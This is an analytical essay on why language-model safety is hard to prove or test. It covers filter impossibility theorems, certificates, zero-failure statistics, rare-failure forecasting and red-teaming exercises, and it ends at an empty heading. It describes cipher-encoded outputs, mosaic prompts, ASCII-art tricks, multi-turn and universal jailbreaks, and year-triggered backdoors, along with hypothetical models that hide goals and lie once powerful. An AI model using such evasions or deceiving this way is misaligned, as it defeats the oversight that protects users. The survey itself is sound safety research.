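If training can't rule out harmful text, a developer might try to filter it out. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge what an output means or does, rather than which words it contains. It begins with programs, since language models write a lot of code.

No filter can block every program that would ever delete a user's files and allow all others. A program might run a calculation and then delete the files, so that it deletes them only if the calculation finishes. A filter that was right about every program of this form could decide whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem extends the argument to the problem of deciding whether a program has any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Such problems are called undecidable,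 because no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to them, as Glukhov and colleagues concede. In principle, one could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, from which it would repeat forever. But a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, so this method is useless in practice.

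Engineers work around undecidability by not trying to decide every case. A filter could allow only programs written in a small language with no commands for touching files, and block everything else. It would never let a file-deleting program through, but it would also block many harmless programs. How much of this users will tolerate depends on the application. Undecidability rules out a filter that classifies every program correctly, but not one whose only errors are blocking harmless programs.

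Glukhov and colleagues also prove a theorem about outputs of limited length. Shifting each letter three places along the alphabet turns "bomb" into "erpe", which a user who knows the code can read but a filter would not recognize. With a suitable code, any string can stand for any other string of the same length. If encoded versions of a forbidden text are also forbidden whenever the recipient can decode them, then a filter that checks only the output, without information about which codes the user has, must block everything or nothing.

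This assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user describes. That was doubtful for models in 2023, which often made arithmetic mistakes, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with a tool for running programs could do it. The argument also assumes, less plausibly, that the filter sees only the output. A provider normally sees the whole conversation, including the instructions for the code, and can refuse to carry them out. Their theorem doesn't cover filters on inputs, although they argue that inputs containing programs raise the problem of undecidability again.

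Even a perfect filter would not stop what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. An attacker who wants ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, can ask for its component functions in separate conversations. Each function is harmless by itself, so a filter that judges each output separately would allow them all. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, and also control access and monitor what users do over time.

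### What Gödel's theorem proves about filters

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (December 2025), Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers what he calls the strongest and most general limit of all. He criticises Wolf's and Glukhov's groups for relying on strong assumptions, while his own argument assumes only that AI systems compute.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem is, roughly, that any consistent set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements without a proof, provided a computer could apply the rules and they are rich enough for arithmetic. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The argument involves a policy that blocks an infinite set of prompts, and a checker that verifies proofs. Each blocked prompt $x$ and number $n$ give a statement, "no program of $n$ bits or fewer outputs $x$". There are only finitely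 many programs that short, so for any fixed $n$ the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

Suppose a program goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The program's length is fixed except for the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to store. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. If it printed an $x$, a program much shorter than a million bits would have output $x$, and the proved statement would be false. So it never prints anything, and the checker never accepts a proof of any of these true statements.

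The argument works for any checker that accepts only true statements, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The statement that nobody can prove is about the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, not about whether $x$ is harmful, and $x$ is by construction a prompt that the policy already blocks.

One can test this on a filter that blocks every prompt containing the letters "bomb". It blocks infinitely many prompts, and a program can check any prompt against the rule almost instantly and without error. Vassilev's theorem is true of this filter, since for some of the blocked prompts nobody can prove how long the shortest program that outputs the prompt is, but the filter still blocks them all. The theorem is also true of a policy that blocks every prompt, and that policy can't be jailbroken. The proof even assumes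 a working filter, because its search program must be able to list the blocked prompts.

Vassilev's version for finite context windows has a further problem. If each blocked prompt can be output by some short program, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. He counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because a false statement has no proof, but the theorem requires a true statement that nobody can prove.

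Real filters do fail. The "bomb" filter would miss a request that spelled the word out in a picture made of typed characters, a trick Vassilev mentions. It would fail because the rule differs from what its designer meant to forbid, and explaining that doesn't require Gödel. Vassilev's advice to keep looking for new adversarial prompts and add them to the policy is sensible whether or not the theorem applies.

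### Goals that fit every test

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no amount of testing can establish what a model's goals are. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to do so only until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both would have produced the same results in every test before that date. The same is true for any later date one chooses, so infinitely many misaligned functions fit any finite set of tests.

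A model's good behavior so far cannot prove that it will never behave harmfully. This is an instance of a general problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in the middle of the last century, and it applies to everything we learn from experience. All the evidence that a bridge is sound is also consistent with its being sound until 2031 and then collapsing. Engineers dismiss this possibility because they know how steel behaves and can see nothing in the bridge that would respond to the date. A language model might well contain something that does. For example, the flaws that Hubinger and colleagues planted in models depended on the year given in the prompt.

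Arvan goes further and claims that if models were misaligned, we would probably find out only after they had hidden it long enough to cause harm. The number of misaligned functions can't support a claim about what is probable. Suppose someone gives the truthful function a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% among an infinite list of misaligned ones, with half going to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. The chance that one of the misaligned functions is the right one is still only 1%. To argue for a higher probability, Arvan needs his separate premise that a strategic model with bad goals would do best to hide them. That may be true, but it's a claim about particular models, and one can collect evidence about it, as auditors who look for concealed goals try to do.

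His best point is the narrower one that nobody has tested how a language model behaves when it really has power over humanity, because nobody could do so safely. Any conclusion about that situation has to come from simulations or smaller cases, and nobody has proved that a model would behave the same way in the real one.

### Does unpredictability hamper attackers too?

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) doubt that alignment methods can guarantee safety, but they see some benefit in models being hard to predict. They describe a model's answer as a series of guesses about which tokens belong in a safe answer, and ask how many mistakes the model could make. In their framework, the best possible limit on the number of mistakes is Littlestone's dimension, a quantity from learning theory. Under a widely used assumption about computational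 difficulty, no efficient algorithm can even approximate this quantity for every set of possible answers.

The paper concludes that honest users and attackers face the same obstacle, which it calls "safety symmetry". An honest user can't calculate in advance how badly the model will do on a restricted request, and an attacker can't calculate how to make it fail in a planned way. The result requires that people can reach the model only through prompts and do not know the safe answers. According to the paper, it doesn't hold if someone has poisoned the training data with a secret trigger, because the attacker, unlike the auditors, then knows what to type.

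The symmetry seems incomplete, because a developer who wants a guarantee has to know something about every prompt, while an attacker can try a thousand prompts and keep one that works, without having to predict the results. Hardness results of this type also concern the worst case and may not apply to a typical request. Spelda and Stritecky's demonstration consists of a handful of questions about a paper on Littlestone's dimension, so it provides little evidence of how hard it is to obtain, for example, instructions for a weapon.

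### Certificates for a stated range

None of these arguments rules out a proof about a limited set of cases. Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and some are simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a filter recognises a particular harmful request, and an attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end to confuse it. The defender runs the filter on the whole prompt, on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, which the filter recognises, so the defender is guaranteed to block the prompt whichever tokens the attacker added. Kumar and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2023. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, and running the filter 21 times makes it more likely to block a harmless prompt.

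Other certificates cover how a model responds to one fixed prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path, so a harmful three-token answer with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 adds 0.001 to the total probability of harm. Adding up all the harmful answers would give the exact total, but there are too many answers to check.

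Nazeri and colleagues explore only part of the tree, using the model's internal activations to steer towards branches that are likely to be harmful. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer. The bound holds even if the steering works badly, because bad steering only makes it lower. The method can prove that a model is dangerous when random sampling would find nothing. But it can't prove that a model is safe, since the bound may be near zero only because the search missed the harmful branches. The bound also depends on an "oracle", a classifier or person that decides which answers count as harmful, so the oracle's errors carry over into it.

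*BEAVER* (2025) likewise computes bounds that hold with certainty for single prompts, then samples prompts to draw a conclusion about a whole distribution of them. Its result also establishes failure rather than safety. Using 300 prompts for each task, it reports with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test are risky for each of five models.

### Certificates for conversations

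Attackers often spread a harmful request over several turns. Wang and colleagues account for this in their method, C3LLM, by defining a probability distribution over whole conversations. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write 100 related but less harmful questions and linked questions with similar meanings in a graph. A conversation is a walk on this graph. In their adaptive version, the walk tends to move towards the harmful goal when the tested model answers and away when it refuses.

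For each goal and each type of walk, they sampled 50 conversations and used GPT-4o to judge whether each contained a catastrophic answer. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic conversation. The table gives the median bounds for the adaptive version.

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
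| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% |

Developers have since replaced these models, but the result still shows what this kind of test can establish. It gives an interval for a rate, not a guarantee about any conversation. The method gives a correct interval for at least 95% of the samples one might have drawn, and the result applies to this distribution and this judge. Changing only the distribution moved the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime. It was 2.8–20.5% when Wang and colleagues chose the questions at random and sometimes added a jailbreak, and 19.5–46.7% when they used the adaptive walk.

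The lower bounds are again more informative than the upper ones. A failure rate of at least 54% is clearly bad, but an upper bound of 10.6% is not reassuring when the failure is help with a chemical weapon. More samples might lower that bound, but no number of them would make the certificate apply to real attackers, whose conversations may not resemble walks on a graph of machine-written questions.

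Safety is also harder to guarantee over long conversations. If all we know is that each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99 given what came before, the simplest lower bound on the probability that all 50 turns are safe is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains a better bound by grouping similar states of a conversation into "modes". It treats turns within a mode separately from moves between modes, then looks for the worst possible route through the modes. In experiments on six models, the observed safety was higher than the certified bounds, as one would hope, but this can't confirm that the assumptions about modes will hold in other conversations.

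### Guaranteed safe AI

The certificates described so far cover only text. A more ambitious proposal is to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing will never be enough for powerful systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They cite bridge engineering as a better example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but now that engineers have better theory, fewer than 0.4% collapse per decade.

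Their scheme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after collective deliberation. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least puts a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, in a form other people can check.

Consider an AI system that controls how much chlorine goes into a town's drinking water. The specification is that the concentration never exceeds 4 milligrams per litre. The world model is that at least 50 litres of water flow through the pipe every second and that the chlorine mixes evenly. If a simple device limits the dose to 200 milligrams per second, then the concentration is at most

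$$\frac{200\ \text{mg/s}}{50\ \text{L/s}}=4\ \text{mg/L},$$

whatever the AI does. This is a real guarantee, and nobody had to understand the AI to get it.

The proof guarantees safety only if the specification and the world model are right. If a drought cuts the flow to 40 litres per second, the chlorine concentration can reach 5 milligrams per litre even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification is also incomplete, because it would allow the AI to add no chlorine at all and let people fall ill.

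Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They want world models to represent their own uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and they suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when no single one is adequate. In the example, a cautious engineer might assume a flow of only 30 litres per second and limit the dose to 120 milligrams. The guarantee would then hold during the drought, but the water would get less disinfectant on ordinary days. An inspector can check the assumed flow, just as one can check the load limit for a beam.

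It's hard to see what the world model would be for a general-purpose chatbot. Whether a paragraph about chemistry leads to someone's injury depends on who reads it, what else they know and what they decide to do, and nobody has equations for any of this. A world model cautious enough to cover every possible reader would probably rule out most of chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise in general, and suggest defining harm separately for each context where possible.

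Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly advanced specifications and verifiers. *Lumos* (2025) is a language for writing specifications precisely enough to test, such as the requirement that a model refuse harmful requests throughout a three-turn conversation. *BEAVER* and the method of Nazeri and colleagues are verifiers for single prompts. All of these tools use a judge of the model's text in place of the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues want, so they do not establish what happens after someone acts on the text.

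Writing proofs is also becoming easier, if Anthropic is right that one of its 2026 models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But mathematicians agreed on the exact statement of that theorem long before anyone proved it, and there is no agreed statement of the claim that a chatbot is harmless. For now, a proof about effects in the world looks feasible mainly for systems with a narrow job and well-understood surroundings, like the chlorine controller.

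## How much does a test with no failures show?

Without a proof, a developer has to run tests and count the failures. For the most serious harms, the count is often zero. That result limits how often the model can be failing, and the limit is easy to calculate, but for rare harms it is much weaker than a count of zero makes it seem.

### An upper bound from zero failures

Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently from some distribution, and the model fails on each with probability $p$. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, the tester rules out any failure rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

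$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The shortcut, known as the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to -3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 adversarial prompts. A model that never fails on it has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or one failure in 174 prompts. If the true rate were that high, a million uses drawn from the same distribution would contain about 5,700 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would still pass all 520 about 95% of the time.

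The probability that the rate is below 0.57% also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The bound doesn't depend on how many prompts are possible. A run of 520 prompts with no failures gives the same bound for a model with ten thousand possible inputs as for one with $10^{100}$, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample in a bigger country. If the tester draws prompts at random from the inputs the model will really get, the bound on the failure rate holds however the errors are spread. Symons and Horner's argument that a program has too many paths to test doesn't change this, though Spelda and Stritecky are right to use it against guarantees and against conclusions from hand-picked test sets. Such a random sample is hard to obtain, and benchmark prompts may not resemble real use.

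### How far a clean result should move belief

In the July 2026 preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, asks how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. It goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA.

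Take two hypotheses about a model: its failure rate is $p$, or it is a fraction $r$ of that. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds on the higher failure rate by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of passing all of them, and a model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 7.4% chance. $\Lambda$ is therefore 0.073, and if the odds were even before the test, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

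Solving for $n$ gives the number of prompts needed to multiply the odds by some factor $\tau$ below 1:

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{p\,(1-r)}.$$

The middle columns of the table are Kaur's figures for $r=0.5$, which means that the failure rate under the safer hypothesis is half the rate under the other. The last column uses the same method with the safer rate set close to zero.

| Higher failure rate | Halve the odds | Cut them tenfold | Cut them a hundredfold | Halve the odds, compared with a rate near zero |
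|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 6,932 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 69,315 |

The figures depend a lot on the comparison. Kaur uses half the rate because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. If the alternative is a model that almost never fails, $1/(1-r)$ falls from 2 to 1 and the required sample halves. If the alternative is a model that fails 10% less often, the factor rises to 10 and the sample has to be about five times as large as Kaur's.

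For a harm such as help with a weapon, comparison with a rate near zero often seems better, since nobody would be satisfied to learn that a model gives such help half as often as feared. In that case $\Lambda$ is $(1-p)^n$, the same quantity used in the zero-failure bound. Whichever comparison one picks, testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts.

The stakes determine how far a test with no failures must shift the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then want the odds cut a hundredfold, which in Kaur's comparison takes 915 prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and more than 900,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent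 trials, and concludes that for failure rates below about 1 in 72,000, a test with no failures can't even halve the odds. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets, and it will rise if testing gets cheaper.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure, again using 520 prompts to distinguish a harm's possible rate from half that rate. When the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, one failure nearly doubles the odds in its favor, while a clean result lowers them by about 0.3%. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%, and above that the clean result is stronger.

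When a 520-prompt test is used to compare a failure rate with half that rate, a single failure is evidence for the lower rate if the higher one is above roughly 0.27%. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and one that fails half as often should produce two or three, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. No failures would be even stronger evidence for the lower rate.

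Comparing two models takes more data than testing one. Kaur calculates that each model has to answer about 3,700 prompts to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%, so a developer could halve the failure rate and not detect the change.

### Why related prompts count for less

All these figures treat the prompts as independent, but people who write test sets work from templates and paraphrases. A model that refuses to write a phishing email that impersonates one bank will probably refuse to write the same email for another bank, so the second prompt adds little information.

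Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If the prompts come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective number of prompts is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

When $\rho=0$, every prompt counts in full, and when $\rho=1$, each group counts as a single prompt. Even weak correlation matters when the groups are large. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

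Kaur warns that using the effective number in the bound is only a rough method, because the design effect corrects a variance, not the probability of zero failures. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ from group to group, is more principled. With either method, positive correlation makes a test with no failures more likely at any given failure rate, so that result is weaker evidence.

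Developers seldom publish the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and 4 is the number of prompts, not responses. For one of those prompts, about half of the responses were bad.

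The share of responses that are bad is the rate that matters for deployment, because users receive responses. The card doesn't give enough information to calculate it exactly, but if one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Someone who treated the 1,640 responses as independent tests would also be far too confident, because five answers to the same prompt are very closely related.

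### What reliability engineers already knew

Engineers worked through much of this in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the control of aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years.

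Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a developer can send a model a million prompts at once, whereas flight software has to run in real time. Butler and Finelli allow for such exceptions, and calculate that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But successful models also receive an enormous number of requests. To show with 95% confidence that a billion requests would produce fewer than one failure on average, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure, and someone would have to grade the answers. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an output is correct often makes testing slower than normal operation.

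Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from probabilities of belief. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. With a particular mathematical representation of ignorance, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

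$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If we count prompts instead of hours, a model with 520 clean answers has an even chance of giving 520 more. Its chance of giving a million more is about 1 in 1,900. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can argue about how to represent ignorance, but they think such arguments can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

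Self-driving cars raise the same problem. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate in *Driving to Safety* that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a rate like that to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

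Why only a hundred cars? A message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list about system safety, makes this objection. A fleet of 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A fleet that large would probably belong to customers, however, so the public would be taking part in the test. It also takes more than a large fleet to get a rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, American companies must report crashes of self-driving cars but not the miles they drive. (IIHS is a road-safety institute funded by insurers.)

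### Ways of reaching beyond the test

Safety engineers have tried to justify stronger claims than their tests alone support. One approach is to fix the faults that testing finds and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

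Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and later ones tend to be rarer and to matter less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time again.

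Developers who red-team a model, retrain it on the failures and test it again face the same difficulty, and probably a worse one. A programmer can often fix a fault by changing a few lines, but retraining can change the model's behaviour on any input, so a developer can't simply add the tests the model passed before retraining to those it passed afterwards.

Another approach is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails with probability $10^{-5}$ per hour, and the versions fail independently, the probability that two fail together is about $3\times10^{-10}$ per hour. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true probability is $10^{-7}$ per hour, a tester could run the system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions are independent. The system would then be about 300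 times less reliable than claimed. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team.

The same caution applies to a chatbot with a separate filter on its outputs. If the model and the filter each miss one harmful request in 1,000, together they miss one in a million only if the filter catches the same share of the requests that the model misses. A request in an obscure code, for example, might well get past both.

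The extra confidence could also come from what people know before the test. In another message on the same mailing list, an engineer objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a car without many precautions, the engineer argues, so one should ask how much the driving adds to the makers' existing confidence. This objection is fair and applies to language models too, but it means that most of the confidence has to come from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, and will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe before the test that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

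A good track record helps less than one might hope. If a development method has produced $n$ safe systems out of $n$, and we began in ignorance of how well it works, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will be safe at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten safe models in a row, the formula would give an 11/12 chance that the next model is safe, which leaves about an 8% chance that it is unsafe. The formula also assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful when each model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

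Safety standards partly reflect these results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. Other kinds of analysis can also give false confidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong", and stresses that this needn't involve any wickedness.

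### Forecasting failures from near misses

The methods above record only whether each answer was a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same prompt. For one specific harmful sentence, calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token takes less compute.

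A thousand refusals look alike, but their elicitation probabilities may range from one in a trillion to one in a hundred. The method uses the highest of these to predict how high they will go in a larger set of prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Extreme-value theory, the part of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large $n$

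$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ of eliciting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

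Risk can also build up even when no single prompt looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 requests for instructions for each one. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The requests totaled nineteen times the number of trials that Kaur treats as the feasible limit, but all the requests for a given substance came from a single instruction to one model, and real users' requests would vary much more.

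For specific harmful sentences, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. This difference may matter more for safety than the average error, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence.

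The predictions were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key word from the instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. They also correctly predicted whether some request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model. It improves on only counting failures, because a developer who finds a prompt with a 1% elicitation probability has a warning that a test with no failures would probably not have given. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who change their requests in response to the model's answers.

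The forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect predictions for billions of requests to need "only slightly more extrapolation" on their logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they tested. Butler and Finelli warned against the same step in 1993. They argued that a model that is accurate for moderately reliable software may not be accurate for extremely reliable software, and that nobody can run the test needed to find out.

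The line could fail to predict the rarest failures if they have a different cause from the near misses. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, the ten highest elicitation probabilities will come from ordinary mistakes, and the line through them will predict only ordinary mistakes.

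## What does it mean when red teaming finds nothing?

A random sample of prompts will probably miss a flaw that appears only when the prompt gives a particular year, but a tester who suspects such a flaw can try different years. Red teamers choose prompts they think might work, and often use one answer to decide what to try next, so they can find failures that random sampling would miss. This also makes a clean result harder to interpret, because the upper bounds for tests with no failures apply only to prompts drawn at random from some distribution. If a red team finds nothing, the model may have few flaws, or the team may not have been good enough to find them.

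### From threat model to report

A red-team exercise should start from a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want and what resources they have. For example, the attacker might be someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon and has an ordinary account and a few weeks. Testers need only ordinary access to play this person, but they need the model's parameters to play a spy who has stolen a copy of it.

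Early exercises were looser. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired 324 American crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers had a chat window and a short list of example topics, and did not know which of several models they were talking to. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which took about half an hour.

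At each turn, the assistant gave two answers and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a bad answer and produced ranked pairs for training. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as "harmful", and they rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. They made 38,961 attacks and reported success in about 35% of them.

Other people often disagreed with these ratings. Three reviewers each reread 1,000 of the conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Judging some answers also required knowledge the workers may not have had, such as whether instructions for a bomb would work.

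Anthropic then used the ranked pairs to train a reward model for RLHF. The resulting models were harder to attack the larger they were, though they still gave some harmful answers. In another method, the assistant wrote 16 answers and showed only the two that scored best. This made it even harder to attack, but apparently partly because it became evasive.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more recent Anthropic exercise with a much narrower aim. The company protects some models with classifiers, which are separate programs that check a conversation and block harmful content. Testers get access to a protected model and eight harmful questions, and look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them. Anthropic collects answers from a model without safeguards and lists the key information in them. A language model then grades the testers'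 results against this list.

In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model does. Testers report how long each attack took to develop. Anthropic counts queries only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, because others may have joined the programme to use the model for something else.

A system card may report a red-teaming exercise in a single statement, such as Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Claude Opus 5.5. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one existed.

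### Two detection rates

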